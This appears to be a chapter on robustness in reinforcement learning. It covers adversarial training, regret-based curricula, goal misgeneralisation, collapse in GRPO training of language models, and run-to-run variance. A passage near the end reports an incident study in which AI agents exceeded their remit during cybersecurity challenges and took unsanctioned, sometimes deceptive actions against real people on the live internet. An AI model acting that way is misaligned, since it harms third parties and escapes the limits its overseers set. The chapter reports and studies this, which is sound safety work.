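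The update also uses only ten of the 100 episodes. If the episodes are about equally noisy, this makes the estimated direction of improvement about three times as noisy. Low returns can also be due to bad luck. A walker that trips by chance on an easy floor can end up in the worst ten along with walkers that fell on ice, and the update treats them the same.

### A trained adversary

When training conditions are sampled at random, the agent can learn from a difficult condition only once it has been sampled. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead trains a second agent, the adversary, to create difficulties. In a walking task, the adversary pushes the walker with a limited force, for example at its feet, and receives the negative of the walker's reward. RARL alternates between training the walker against a fixed adversary and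 training the adversary against a fixed walker.

Pinto and colleagues reported that robots trained this way coped better with changes in body mass and floor friction than robots trained normally, even though the adversary changed neither. They attributed this to errors in the simulator acting like extra forces. A heavier torso, for example, pulls a walking robot down much as a push from above would.

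If the force limit is so high that the adversary can knock the walker over at the first step, the walker has nothing to learn from, and if it is so low that the adversary can barely nudge the walker, training hardly changes. The walker also learns to resist only the pushes the adversary has found. This can be a serious weakness. New adversaries still beat the Go program KataGo after it had gone through nine rounds of training against earlier ones.

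### Starting episodes where the agent falls short

A third approach uses tests during training to decide where the next episodes should begin. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, added this to DQN. Their method, RARE, returns the agent to an earlier situation without touching the network's weights, unlike the resets described earlier. It works in a loop:

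1. During training, the program saves states that look informative, either because they are unfamiliar or because the value estimates before and after a step don't fit together.
2. Every 10,000 episodes, it runs the current policy many times from each saved state and measures, for example, how often it reaches the goal.
3. It estimates the *regret* of each state, which is the best result possible from there minus the current result.
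4. It starts more of the following episodes in states with high regret, or uses the experience from those episodes more often.

The best possible result is unknown, so the program substitutes the best result it has measured so far from similar states. It also keeps training the agent from the original starting positions so that the agent doesn't forget the actual task.

Choosing states by regret, the gap between the agent's performance and the best achievable, works better than choosing those with the lowest scores. Suppose the agent reaches the goal 55% of the time from state A, where the best possible policy would reach it 60% of the time, and 70% of the time from state B, where 95% is possible. Selecting by lowest score would choose A, where the agent can gain at most 5 percentage points, while selecting by regret would choose B, where it can gain up to 25. Gros and colleagues built a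 racetrack with a narrow alley that even a perfect driver would often fail to get through. When they selected by low scores, the agent spent too much of its training in the alley. Selecting by regret gave it less practice there and improved its performance from the original start.

On another racetrack, the car reached the goal with a probability of 0.74 using RARE, 0.65 using Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states, and 0.5 using plain DQN. RARE also did better than these methods on two of the three maps in the main comparison and about as well as most of them on the easiest one. In a grid with a door and moving obstacles, RARE found the goal but DQN never did. However, the averages leave out every run that never reached the goal, so they don't show how often training succeeds.

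The tests can also take a lot of computation. During training, Gros and colleagues estimated the probability of reaching the goal to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A standard statistical bound requires about 740 episodes per state for this, which would mean roughly 110,000 test episodes after every 10,000 training episodes for the 151 states saved on one of their maps. A less strict bound would require fewer, but a comparison that counts only training episodes would still greatly understate the computation the method needs.

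### Minimax regret

The adversary in RARL tries to make the walker's return as low as possible. If it could choose any environment, training would maximise the minimum return, as in the robust decision processes described earlier. That objective gives no guidance if one environment is unsolvable. Here are two walkers on three floors, one of them so slippery that nobody could stand on it:

| Floor | Best possible return | Walker A | Walker B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
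|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 950 | 900 | 300 | 50 | 650 |
| Rough | 800 | 700 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| Frictionless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum return | | 0 | 0 | | |
| Maximum regret | | | | 100 | 650 |

Every policy has a minimum return of 0 here, so the objective doesn't rank A above the others. A floor that is very difficult but not impossible causes a milder version of the same problem. If no policy can score more than 200 on it, the minimum can't exceed 200, so raising the return on a dry floor from 250 to 900 doesn't improve the objective.

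*Minimax regret* compares each result with what was possible there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The aim is to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all environments. The frictionless floor no longer affects the choice, because no policy could do better there. A is now preferred to B because its maximum regret is 100, compared with 650 for B. An adversary that looks for high regret chooses floors where the walker fails but another policy would succeed.

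A policy can have low regret and still earn a low return. On the frictionless floor, both walkers fall even though they have zero regret. An engineer who must prevent every fall still has to keep the robot off such floors.

### Cheese in the corner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used minimax regret to try to prevent *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one of their tasks, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner still navigates there skilfully when the cheese is elsewhere.

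Such a mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it isn't. An adversary that looks for high regret will keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. If the agent can see the whole maze, one policy can in principle be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. If a policy's maximum regret is at most ε, its average regret is also at most ε, however the mix of mazes changes after training.

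The researchers tested this with PPO on three tasks. In each task, some layouts reveal the difference between the two goals. The researchers varied the share of these layouts in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with none of them and with nothing else. They tested the agents only on these layouts. The last column gives roughly the share that domain randomisation needed to teach the right goal.

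| Task | Right goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect more keys than needed | 10% |

They compared this with two methods that select layouts with high regret. The first, robust prioritised level replay, generates random layouts, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. The second, ACCEL, also creates similar layouts by making small random changes to the ones it trains on.

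In most cases, the regret-based methods learned the right goal from fewer revealing layouts than domain randomisation needed. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all of them succeeded when 1% of the layouts were revealing, while domain randomisation failed. The best version of ACCEL succeeded on all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, including one revealing layout in 100,000.

That version calculated the best possible return in each maze exactly, which few real applications could do. The ordinary versions used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that maze, which can be far too low. Suppose an agent could score 10 in a maze but has never scored more than 2. Its estimated regret is then close to zero although its true regret is 8, so the program discards a maze it should keep. This happened with keys and chests, where high scores in the revealing mazes were hard to reach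 by chance, and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation.

The methods also failed when revealing layouts were too rare or missing. Level replay can only keep layouts that the generator has produced. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary layout into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could, agents trained with ACCEL learned the right goal even though the original training set contained no revealing layouts. All of these methods depend on a correct reward in the rare layouts. If the designer's reward function rewards reaching the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, more practice in those mazes will reinforce the wrong goal.

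### The price of caution

Planning for the worst environment lowers performance in the others. A walker that has to cope with ice may take short, slow steps on a dry floor too, especially if it can't tell the two apart. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop in performance in a very simple setting. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possible world a probability and maximises its expected reward across them. An *infra-Bayesian* agent can leave some of these probabilities unspecified and chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the worst world it considers possible.

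The agents chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, but not safe ones, the better machine also had a small chance of a catastrophe, a reward of −1,000. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always chose the machine with the higher expected reward. Regret is the total over a run.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
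|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent was much safer than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations, but no safer than one with correct expectations. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times higher. Each choice of the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices. Whether the extra regret is worth accepting depends on how bad a catastrophe is and how much the designer trusts the 1% estimate. These agents used no neural networks and their choices didn't affect later situations, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off but provides little evidence about how such a method would work in deep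 reinforcement learning.

### Harder training, and limits to the range

A wider range of conditions makes the task harder to learn. A network trained to walk on ice, gravel and slopes may need more capacity and many more episodes than one trained to walk only on a dry floor. If the range is too wide for the network, it may walk badly everywhere. Engineers can begin with a narrow range and widen it as the agent improves, but they then have to decide when to do so.

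Adversarial training could add instability because the adversary changes in response to the policy. Suppose the walker learns to lean left to resist pushes from the left. The adversary switches to pushing from the right, the walker learns to lean right, and the adversary switches back. This cycle can continue without the walker ever learning to resist pushes from both sides. The constant change in the training data might also speed up plasticity loss, since Klein and colleagues consider such change its most likely cause. However, Pinto and colleagues reported that RARL made training more stable on their robots. The effect probably depends on the task and the adversary's strength, so an engineer should compare several runs with and without the adversary before assuming that it will help or harm stability.

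None of these methods protects an agent outside the set of conditions the designer chose. A walker trained on every level of friction from ice to rubber may still fall if a motor fails. The minimax regret guarantee also covers only environments in that set.

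## Instability when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned to write by predicting text. Developers then have it attempt, for example, thousands of maths problems while a program checks the answers. The state is the text so far, each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word), and one complete answer is an episode. The reward usually comes only at the end, often after thousands of tokens, and is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

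A language model can already solve some of the problems when reinforcement learning begins, so a bad run can destroy existing abilities, whereas a walking robot starts with random movements and has few abilities to lose. Measuring how often this happens also takes much more computation for language models. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs, and each of their longest runs took about 44 hours on 256 graphics processors. A hundred such runs, the number Tanaka and Mahmood used for each control task, would take over a million processor-hours.

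### GRPO compares answers to the same problem

Many developers use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It does without PPO's critic. Instead, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm compares their rewards. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, give the advantage of answer i in a group with rewards R as

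A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

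GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when an answer is wrong, it lowers the probability of a correct first step along with that of the mistake that follows. It then applies PPO's clipped objective to each token, where the ratio ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answer.

### What a collapse looks like

Engineers usually watch the reward during training, the accuracy on separate test problems, and the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the policy has drifted. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which the reward suddenly dropped while the KL divergence rose sharply and stayed high.

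*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of collapse for maths. A run counts as collapsed when its average answer length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. This definition suits a model that stops writing out long reasoning, but it would not cover one that writes long nonsense.

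A rising reward can also hide the early stages of a collapse. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine and tracked the probability the model gave to correct answers. In one run, this probability stagnated, then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. After that, the probability fell sharply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed.

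### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. Both use the same weights, but their rounding errors differ, so one might give a token a probability of 0.50 and the other 0.48. The data then comes from a slightly different policy than the one the algorithm is updating.

To isolate this effect, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses a system in which the two sets of probabilities agree exactly. In comparisons with this system, the mismatch alone was a significant trigger of collapse.

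The mismatch can also grow during training. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, observed this in a 30-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model, in which only a few of many subnetworks process each token. The mismatch grew even though both programs received the same weights at every step. Dong and colleagues argue that the mismatch distorts the training objective so that it rewards weights on which the two programs disagree even more.

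The standard remedy is an *importance weight*, the token's probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program. In the example above, the weight is 0.50/0.48 or its inverse, a correction of only about 4%. Over a whole answer, however, the weights multiply. If each of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 1.01, the answer has a weight of about 21,000 and far outweighs the rest of the batch. Developers therefore cap the weights, which makes the updates steadier but leaves some of the error uncorrected.

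In Dong and colleagues' experiment, capping the weights improved test accuracy and slowed but did not stop the growth of the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that such corrections sometimes only postpone the collapse, and proposes a learning-rate schedule instead. Another option is a cap that gets tighter as the model becomes more confident in a token. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this cap gave the highest average accuracy of the methods tested on three mixture-of-experts models, but average accuracy doesn't measure whether collapses became rarer.

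### Learning from old answers

The generating program may also use old weights. Generating answers is slow, so developers typically make several updates with each batch, and the policy has changed by the last one. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates this lag from the rounding differences and finds that a correction that works for one can fail for the other.

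They track the *effective sample size*, which measures how evenly the importance weights w are spread. As a share of the n samples, it is usually

(Σw)² / (n · Σw²)

The effective sample size divided by the number of samples is 1 for four equal importance weights, but 0.41 for weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1, because one sample dominates. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance weighting failed at the step where this ratio dropped below one half. Li and colleagues' method sends the latest model parameters to the program that generates samples when the ratio drops that low.

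Tian and colleagues trained on much older data by making 1,024 updates per batch of answers, compared with about four in standard GRPO. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm ignored more and more tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

Before the collapse, the model had made many tokens in wrong answers extremely improbable. Tian and colleagues called such a token a trigger when its ratio fell below a threshold such as 0.0001. They then removed different parts of the wrong answers from the update to see which part caused the collapse.

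| Removed from wrong answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| Only the trigger tokens | Collapse |
| Tokens after the first trigger, except other triggers | Stable |
| All tokens after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole answer, if it contains a trigger | Stable |

The damage therefore came mainly from the ordinary tokens after the trigger. Suppose a token's probability was 20% when the model wrote the answer and is 0.001% now. The current model would almost never reach the text after that token, but GRPO still trains on that text. The later tokens can have normal ratios, so clipping each token separately doesn't exclude them.

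Tian and colleagues' method drops the whole of any wrong answer that contains a trigger. It was at least as accurate as standard GRPO on four of five models, and training was 1.53 times as fast on average. The masking tests are good evidence about the cause because they remove one set of tokens at a time. However, they cover only one 7-billion-parameter model and use far older data than most developers do.

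### Wrong answers that begin well

Deng and colleagues blame a different process for the collapse of their search models. Many wrong answers begin with a good search and go wrong later. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers found the same documents as the search in a correct answer.

GRPO gives such a search little credit, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all four answers in the earlier example have the same length and begin with an identical search, the right answer raises the search's probability with a strength of 1.73, and the three wrong ones lower it with a combined strength of 1.73. When the searches are only similar, these effects don't cancel exactly. Improbable tokens produce larger updates, so improbable wrong answers can make similar right answers less probable too, which makes the next update more damaging.

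To test this, the researchers took questions that the model got right in some of eight attempts and wrong in others. They made a single GRPO update for each question, starting from the same weights every time, and measured the probability of the right answers before and after. For models from steps 120 to 140, the update made the right answers less probable on more than half of the questions.

Their remedy adds a penalty when an update lowers the probability of a whole action, such as a search, and applies it only to the tokens responsible. It prevented the collapse and, compared with plain GRPO, raised average scores on seven sets of questions by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Plain GRPO collapsed, so part of these gains comes from avoiding that collapse.

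### Confused tool-call markers

Hao and colleagues found another failure in models that must call several tools in a row. These models write special tokens to mark where a tool call begins and where a message ends. During training with GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model began putting these tokens in ordinary text. Eventually it wrote little except the token that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the token that ends the message.

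The model seems to have kept much of its skill at using tools, because it did comparatively well when the researchers tested it with a different tool-call format. They conclude that training made certain markers too probable rather than erasing that skill.

Supervised training on good examples before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse in this model. A second model, with 1.7 billion parameters, performed much better after the same preparation but still collapsed occasionally. Alternating between supervised and reinforcement learning made training more stable but worsened results on unfamiliar formats and tasks.

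Supervised training before reinforcement learning can also determine whether a model learns anything. *WinDOM* (2026) trained small models to find the right place to click on a screen. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO but no supervised training first gave most of its answers in the wrong format, and its accuracy never exceeded 30%.

### Rewards for short answers

Long answers take more compute, so developers often add a reward for brevity. Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths with a bonus for short correct answers. They also used a second term that made the reward for wrong answers depend on length, and varied its weight, β.

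| Run | Accuracy after 1,200 steps | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| β = 0, first seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed. Even a tiny β can matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four wrong answers have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −0.001, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong answer grouped with three right ones. No normalised advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to claim that advantages can grow without limit when the answers have nearly equal lengths.

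More seriously, their explanation assumes that longer wrong answers lose more reward, but the formula they give for these runs penalises short wrong answers most. It subtracts β(1 − ℓ/L) from the reward for a wrong answer of ℓ tokens, where L is the maximum length. Unless the formula contains a sign error, the explanation doesn't fit the experiment.

The second seed with β = 0 also collapsed, although wrong answers had no length penalty. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the remaining bonus, which can shorten right answers until the model no longer reasons properly. This run also weakens the evidence that β causes collapse. If half of all runs collapsed whatever the value of β, three out of three would collapse one time in eight. However, Lee and colleagues report a similar pattern in a wider comparison of eleven reward designs, so coincidence is not the most likely explanation.

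Their remedy gives the bonus only for correct answers and reduces it when accuracy drops. On the same maths test, it shortened answers by 62% while accuracy stayed close to the starting model's.

### A slowly moving second model

Some developers train language models on problems without known answers. The model writes many answers to each problem, and the training program treats the most common one as right. If the model drifts towards a wrong answer, the target it trains on also changes, much as it does for a critic that bootstraps from its own estimates.

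*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a remedy similar to a target network. It adds a second model, whose weights are a moving average of the first's, to generate a quarter of the answers in the vote. Without the second model, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 79.2% on a maths test but fell to 47.5% by the end of training. With it, the same model ended at 79.7%. Generating more answers per problem without a second model only delayed the collapse.

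This evidence is about training on majority votes, not GRPO in general. When a program checks answers against known solutions, the training target stays fixed. Developers of such systems sometimes add a penalty for drifting from a fixed copy of the starting model, but stable training doesn't always need one. Zheng and colleagues trained their programming models without this penalty.

### Where the explanations compete

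Deng and colleagues object that a mismatch between two programs can't explain why PPO is comparatively stable on search tasks where GRPO collapses. PPO also needs a program to generate answers, so this is a reasonable objection to mismatch as the only cause, but it doesn't conflict with the finding that mismatch can trigger a collapse in GRPO.

Results for clipping are mixed. In Tian and colleagues' tests, clipping to the usual range avoided the collapse. But when Dong and colleagues compared upper limits of 1.2, 1.24 and 1.28, the mismatch between the two programs grew fastest at 1.2, the tightest limit. Clipping whole answers instead of single tokens didn't cause this growth. The two groups used different kinds of model, and one made 1,024 updates per batch while the other made four, so clipping that helps in one setting may do harm in the other.

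The two studies of tool use also describe different failures. Deng and colleagues' models kept making valid searches at a nearly constant rate as they became less confident, whereas Hao and colleagues' model stopped following the tool-call format. Language-model training can probably collapse in several ways. Testing the remedies on the same model and task, with many seeds, would help to distinguish these.

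### How much repeated runs differ

Failures are easy to miss in published results. The engineer Verma (2026) calls the published record "the small fraction of runs that worked" in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed runs.

When researchers do repeat a GRPO run, they typically use three seeds, and the results are often close. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), average accuracy on six maths tests ranged from 49.5% to 50.2% across runs. *WinDOM*'s three runs, which all began from the same supervised model, differed by at most 0.9 points.

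Runs with similar accuracy can differ in other ways. In *QLPO* (2026), three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.5 points in accuracy but 1,076 tokens in answer length, on an average of 9,256. Even a small spread in accuracy can change which method appears better. The main experiment in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) used a seed for which a new method beat GRPO on the first attempt at hard maths problems, 8.6% to 7.6%, but GRPO was slightly ahead with each of the other two seeds. Results vary more on some tasks. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports standard deviations of 5 to 12 points over three GRPO runs.

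### The July 2026 variance budget

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured where such differences come from. They trained a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites from screenshots to correct particular mistakes. It had to stop after placing an order, click on the right field of a form, or click on a filter for remote jobs. For each mistake, they collected three independent batches of training data and trained with eight seeds on each batch, which makes 24 runs. The score was the share of test screens on which the agent took the corrective action. Squaring the standard deviations they report gives these shares of the variance:

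| Source | Stopping | Form field | Job filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data batch | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Training seed | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Choice of test screens | 23% | 35% | 7% |
| Remaining differences between runs | 53% | 35% | 34% |

The training seed accounts for at most about 10% of the variance, but repeated runs can still differ. That figure includes only a seed's average effect over all three batches. If a seed does well with one batch and badly with another, the difference is counted in the last row, together with random variation from the hardware. When an engineer trains again on the same batch with a new seed, the variance in both rows applies, which is about 45% of the total on the job filter. Even training the same configuration twice gave scores of 0.05 and 0.86.

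On the job filter, ten runs on independent batches seemed to fall into two groups, one scoring around 0.80 and the other around 0.09. Three of the ten scored below 0.10. A statistical test for two peaks gave a p-value of 0.07, so the split is likely but not certain. Drawing all the training sets from one batch hid these failures. None of 24 such runs scored below 0.10, and the standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18.

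In an earlier draft of their paper, Sahu and Pandey concluded from 14 failed attempts that training could not teach the agent to click on the filter. Runs with five new seeds scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. They calculate that with a spread this large, comparing single runs would make a real 7.7-point improvement look like a decline at least a third of the time.

These figures may not apply to long GRPO runs on large datasets. They come from one agent, and related tests used only 7 to 14 training examples. The method also combined GRPO with imitation of corrected actions, and in the stopping task the agent learned nothing from GRPO alone. Small batches probably differ more from one another than large ones. In *WinDOM*, the seed also determined which 8,000 prompts were used for training, yet the runs stayed within a point of each other.

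### Could three seeds reveal a rare collapse?

Zheng and colleagues repeated their programming runs with three seeds for each of three reward designs. The 32-billion-parameter model solved about 62% of problems, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point or less. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1 point. The share of incorrect programs varied more. Under one reward design, the larger model gave incorrect programs for 49% of the hard problems, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

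These runs had favourable conditions. They started from a model with supervised training, used a very low learning rate and limited the size of every gradient. The runs with different seeds also all trained on the same problems, so comparing them doesn't show how much results vary with the choice of data.

Three runs are enough to show that typical runs agree, but they can easily miss a rare collapse:

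| Chance that one run collapses | Chance that three runs include no collapse |
|---|---|
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 30% | 34% |

If the three reward designs are equally likely to cause a collapse, all nine runs of the larger model can be counted together, which reduces the uncertainty somewhat. Nine runs without a collapse are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collapse rate of up to 28%. A 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one run in 20 would require 59 runs, which would take about 665,000 processor-hours for a single reward design.

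## Why worst-case behaviour matters for safety

If one training run in 20 collapses, the developer loses some computation. If a walking robot falls in one episode out of 10,000, its average score hardly changes. Neither sounds like a safety problem, but the argument that rare failures matter for safety rests on four premises:

1. Some failures cost more than many successes repay.
2. Wide use brings an agent into rare situations.
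3. Average scores and ordinary tests don't show how the agent behaves in those situations.
4. Training again can produce an agent with the same score and different behaviour.

Run-to-run variation enters only with the premise about training again. The others would hold even if every run produced the same agent.

### What one failure can cost

Suppose each successful trip by a walking robot does 1 unit of good, and the robot fails on average once in 10,000 trips. The 9,999 successful trips outweigh the failure if it does less than 9,999 units of harm. A fall on an empty floor might do 10. If the robot is carrying a hospital patient, a fall could do far more than 9,999, and the robot would do more harm than good even though 99.99% of its trips succeed.

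Maximising expected return can account for rare, severe failures without separate worst-case measures, but only if the designer knows how heavily to penalise them and training includes enough of them to learn from. If one episode in 10,000 ends in failure, a run of 10,000 episodes contains about one failure. A simulator may also treat every fall only as the end of the episode, so that a minor fall and a fatal one receive the same score.

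Averages are least useful when a failure is irreversible, because no later successes can make up for it. If a system fails on one trip in 10,000 and the first failure ends the project, the chance of still operating after 10,000 trips is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. After 50,000 trips it is 0.7%. The most serious concern in AI safety is that a powerful system that fails badly could do permanent damage before anybody can correct it. Good average performance would not be enough for such a system, even if the developer measured it perfectly.

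For many agents, the premise about costs is false. A Go program's blunder, for example, does no lasting harm.

### From a clean test to a million uses

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make ten trips a day completes a million trips in 100 days. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the fleet will fail about 100 times. A test of 1,000 episodes would give little warning, since the chance of seeing no failure is

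0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. The average score wouldn't help either, because failures that score 0 would lower it by only 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, a clean test of this size is even compatible with 3,000 failures in a million trips.

Some developers run much larger tests. OpenAI evaluated its GPT-6 Astra model in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent. The table compares a test of that size with one of 1,000 episodes, assuming that episodes are independent and resemble real use.

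| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 episodes include no failure | Chance that 54,000 include none | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Almost 0% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 58% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 95% | 1 |

The larger test would almost certainly reveal a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but would probably miss one of 1 in 100,000.

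Both assumptions behind the table can fail when a system is widely used. Every robot in the fleet has the same weights, so one unusual situation can affect them all. If the 100 failures come from black ice, they may all happen on the same morning, when the hospital has no spare ambulances. People can also deliberately cause situations that are rare in ordinary use, as they did with the ring attack on KataGo.

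### Ten of 122 attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some models behaved acceptably in most attempts at a task and very badly in a few. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks, over 122 attempts. In ten attempts, an agent went beyond the task and took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, some involving deception, and found no resulting real-world harm.

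The overall share is 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted outside its remit in nine of its 43 attempts (21%), taking 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 attempts (3%), taking the other two actions. The other five models did so in none of their 44 attempts combined. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate were 3%, an evaluator who made only ten attempts would have had about a three in four chance of seeing nothing wrong.

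AISI's "runs" are separate attempts by models that had already finished training, so differences between them reflect variation across episodes of a fixed policy and are not evidence about the effect of training seeds. AISI also did not test whether reinforcement learning, rather than some other part of training, caused the behaviour.

The percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it had to exceed its remit to solve the task, although agents also misbehaved without this mistake. Agents in later attempts found and used things that an earlier agent had left online, so the attempts were not fully independent and the usual confidence intervals would be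 too narrow. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### The same score from different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence that repeated training can produce models that score the same but behave differently. In the paper, a training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data. The procedure can't distinguish between these models, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one it returns.

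One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, infections grow by 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, they also grow by 0.2 per day, so both settings fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in one case and under 5% in the other.

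Neural networks have millions of weights, which leaves far more room for such ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, altered versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 models |
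|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their accuracy was about 24 times as large on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not clearly predict accuracy on pixelated ones, so picking the model with the best score on ordinary photographs would not reliably give a good one for pixelated images.

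In this experiment, the spread between seeds was still much smaller than the loss all the models shared, so an unlucky seed would have hurt a user far less than the common weakness. Pixelation lowered the average model's score by 56 points, and even the best of the 50 classified pixelated images poorly.

A larger classifier did not remove the variation. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of the larger model from the same pre-trained weights. The spread was only 0.8 points on pixelated images but 1.9 points on images with changed contrast, more than twice ResNet-50's. They also compared ten models for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs, which differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. The models' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data. Two of the models estimated probabilities about equally well for each of the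 four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the new one.

### Does this hold for reinforcement learning?

All of these models learned from fixed, labelled data. Reinforcement learning agents collect their own data, which gives two runs more ways to diverge. Recent experiments have found agents with similar scores behaving differently. The three agents that Hussing and colleagues described in 2026 all ran well but began with different movements. Two agents in Dash's grid experiment had nearly equal success rates in training, but one did almost twice as well as the other in evaluation.

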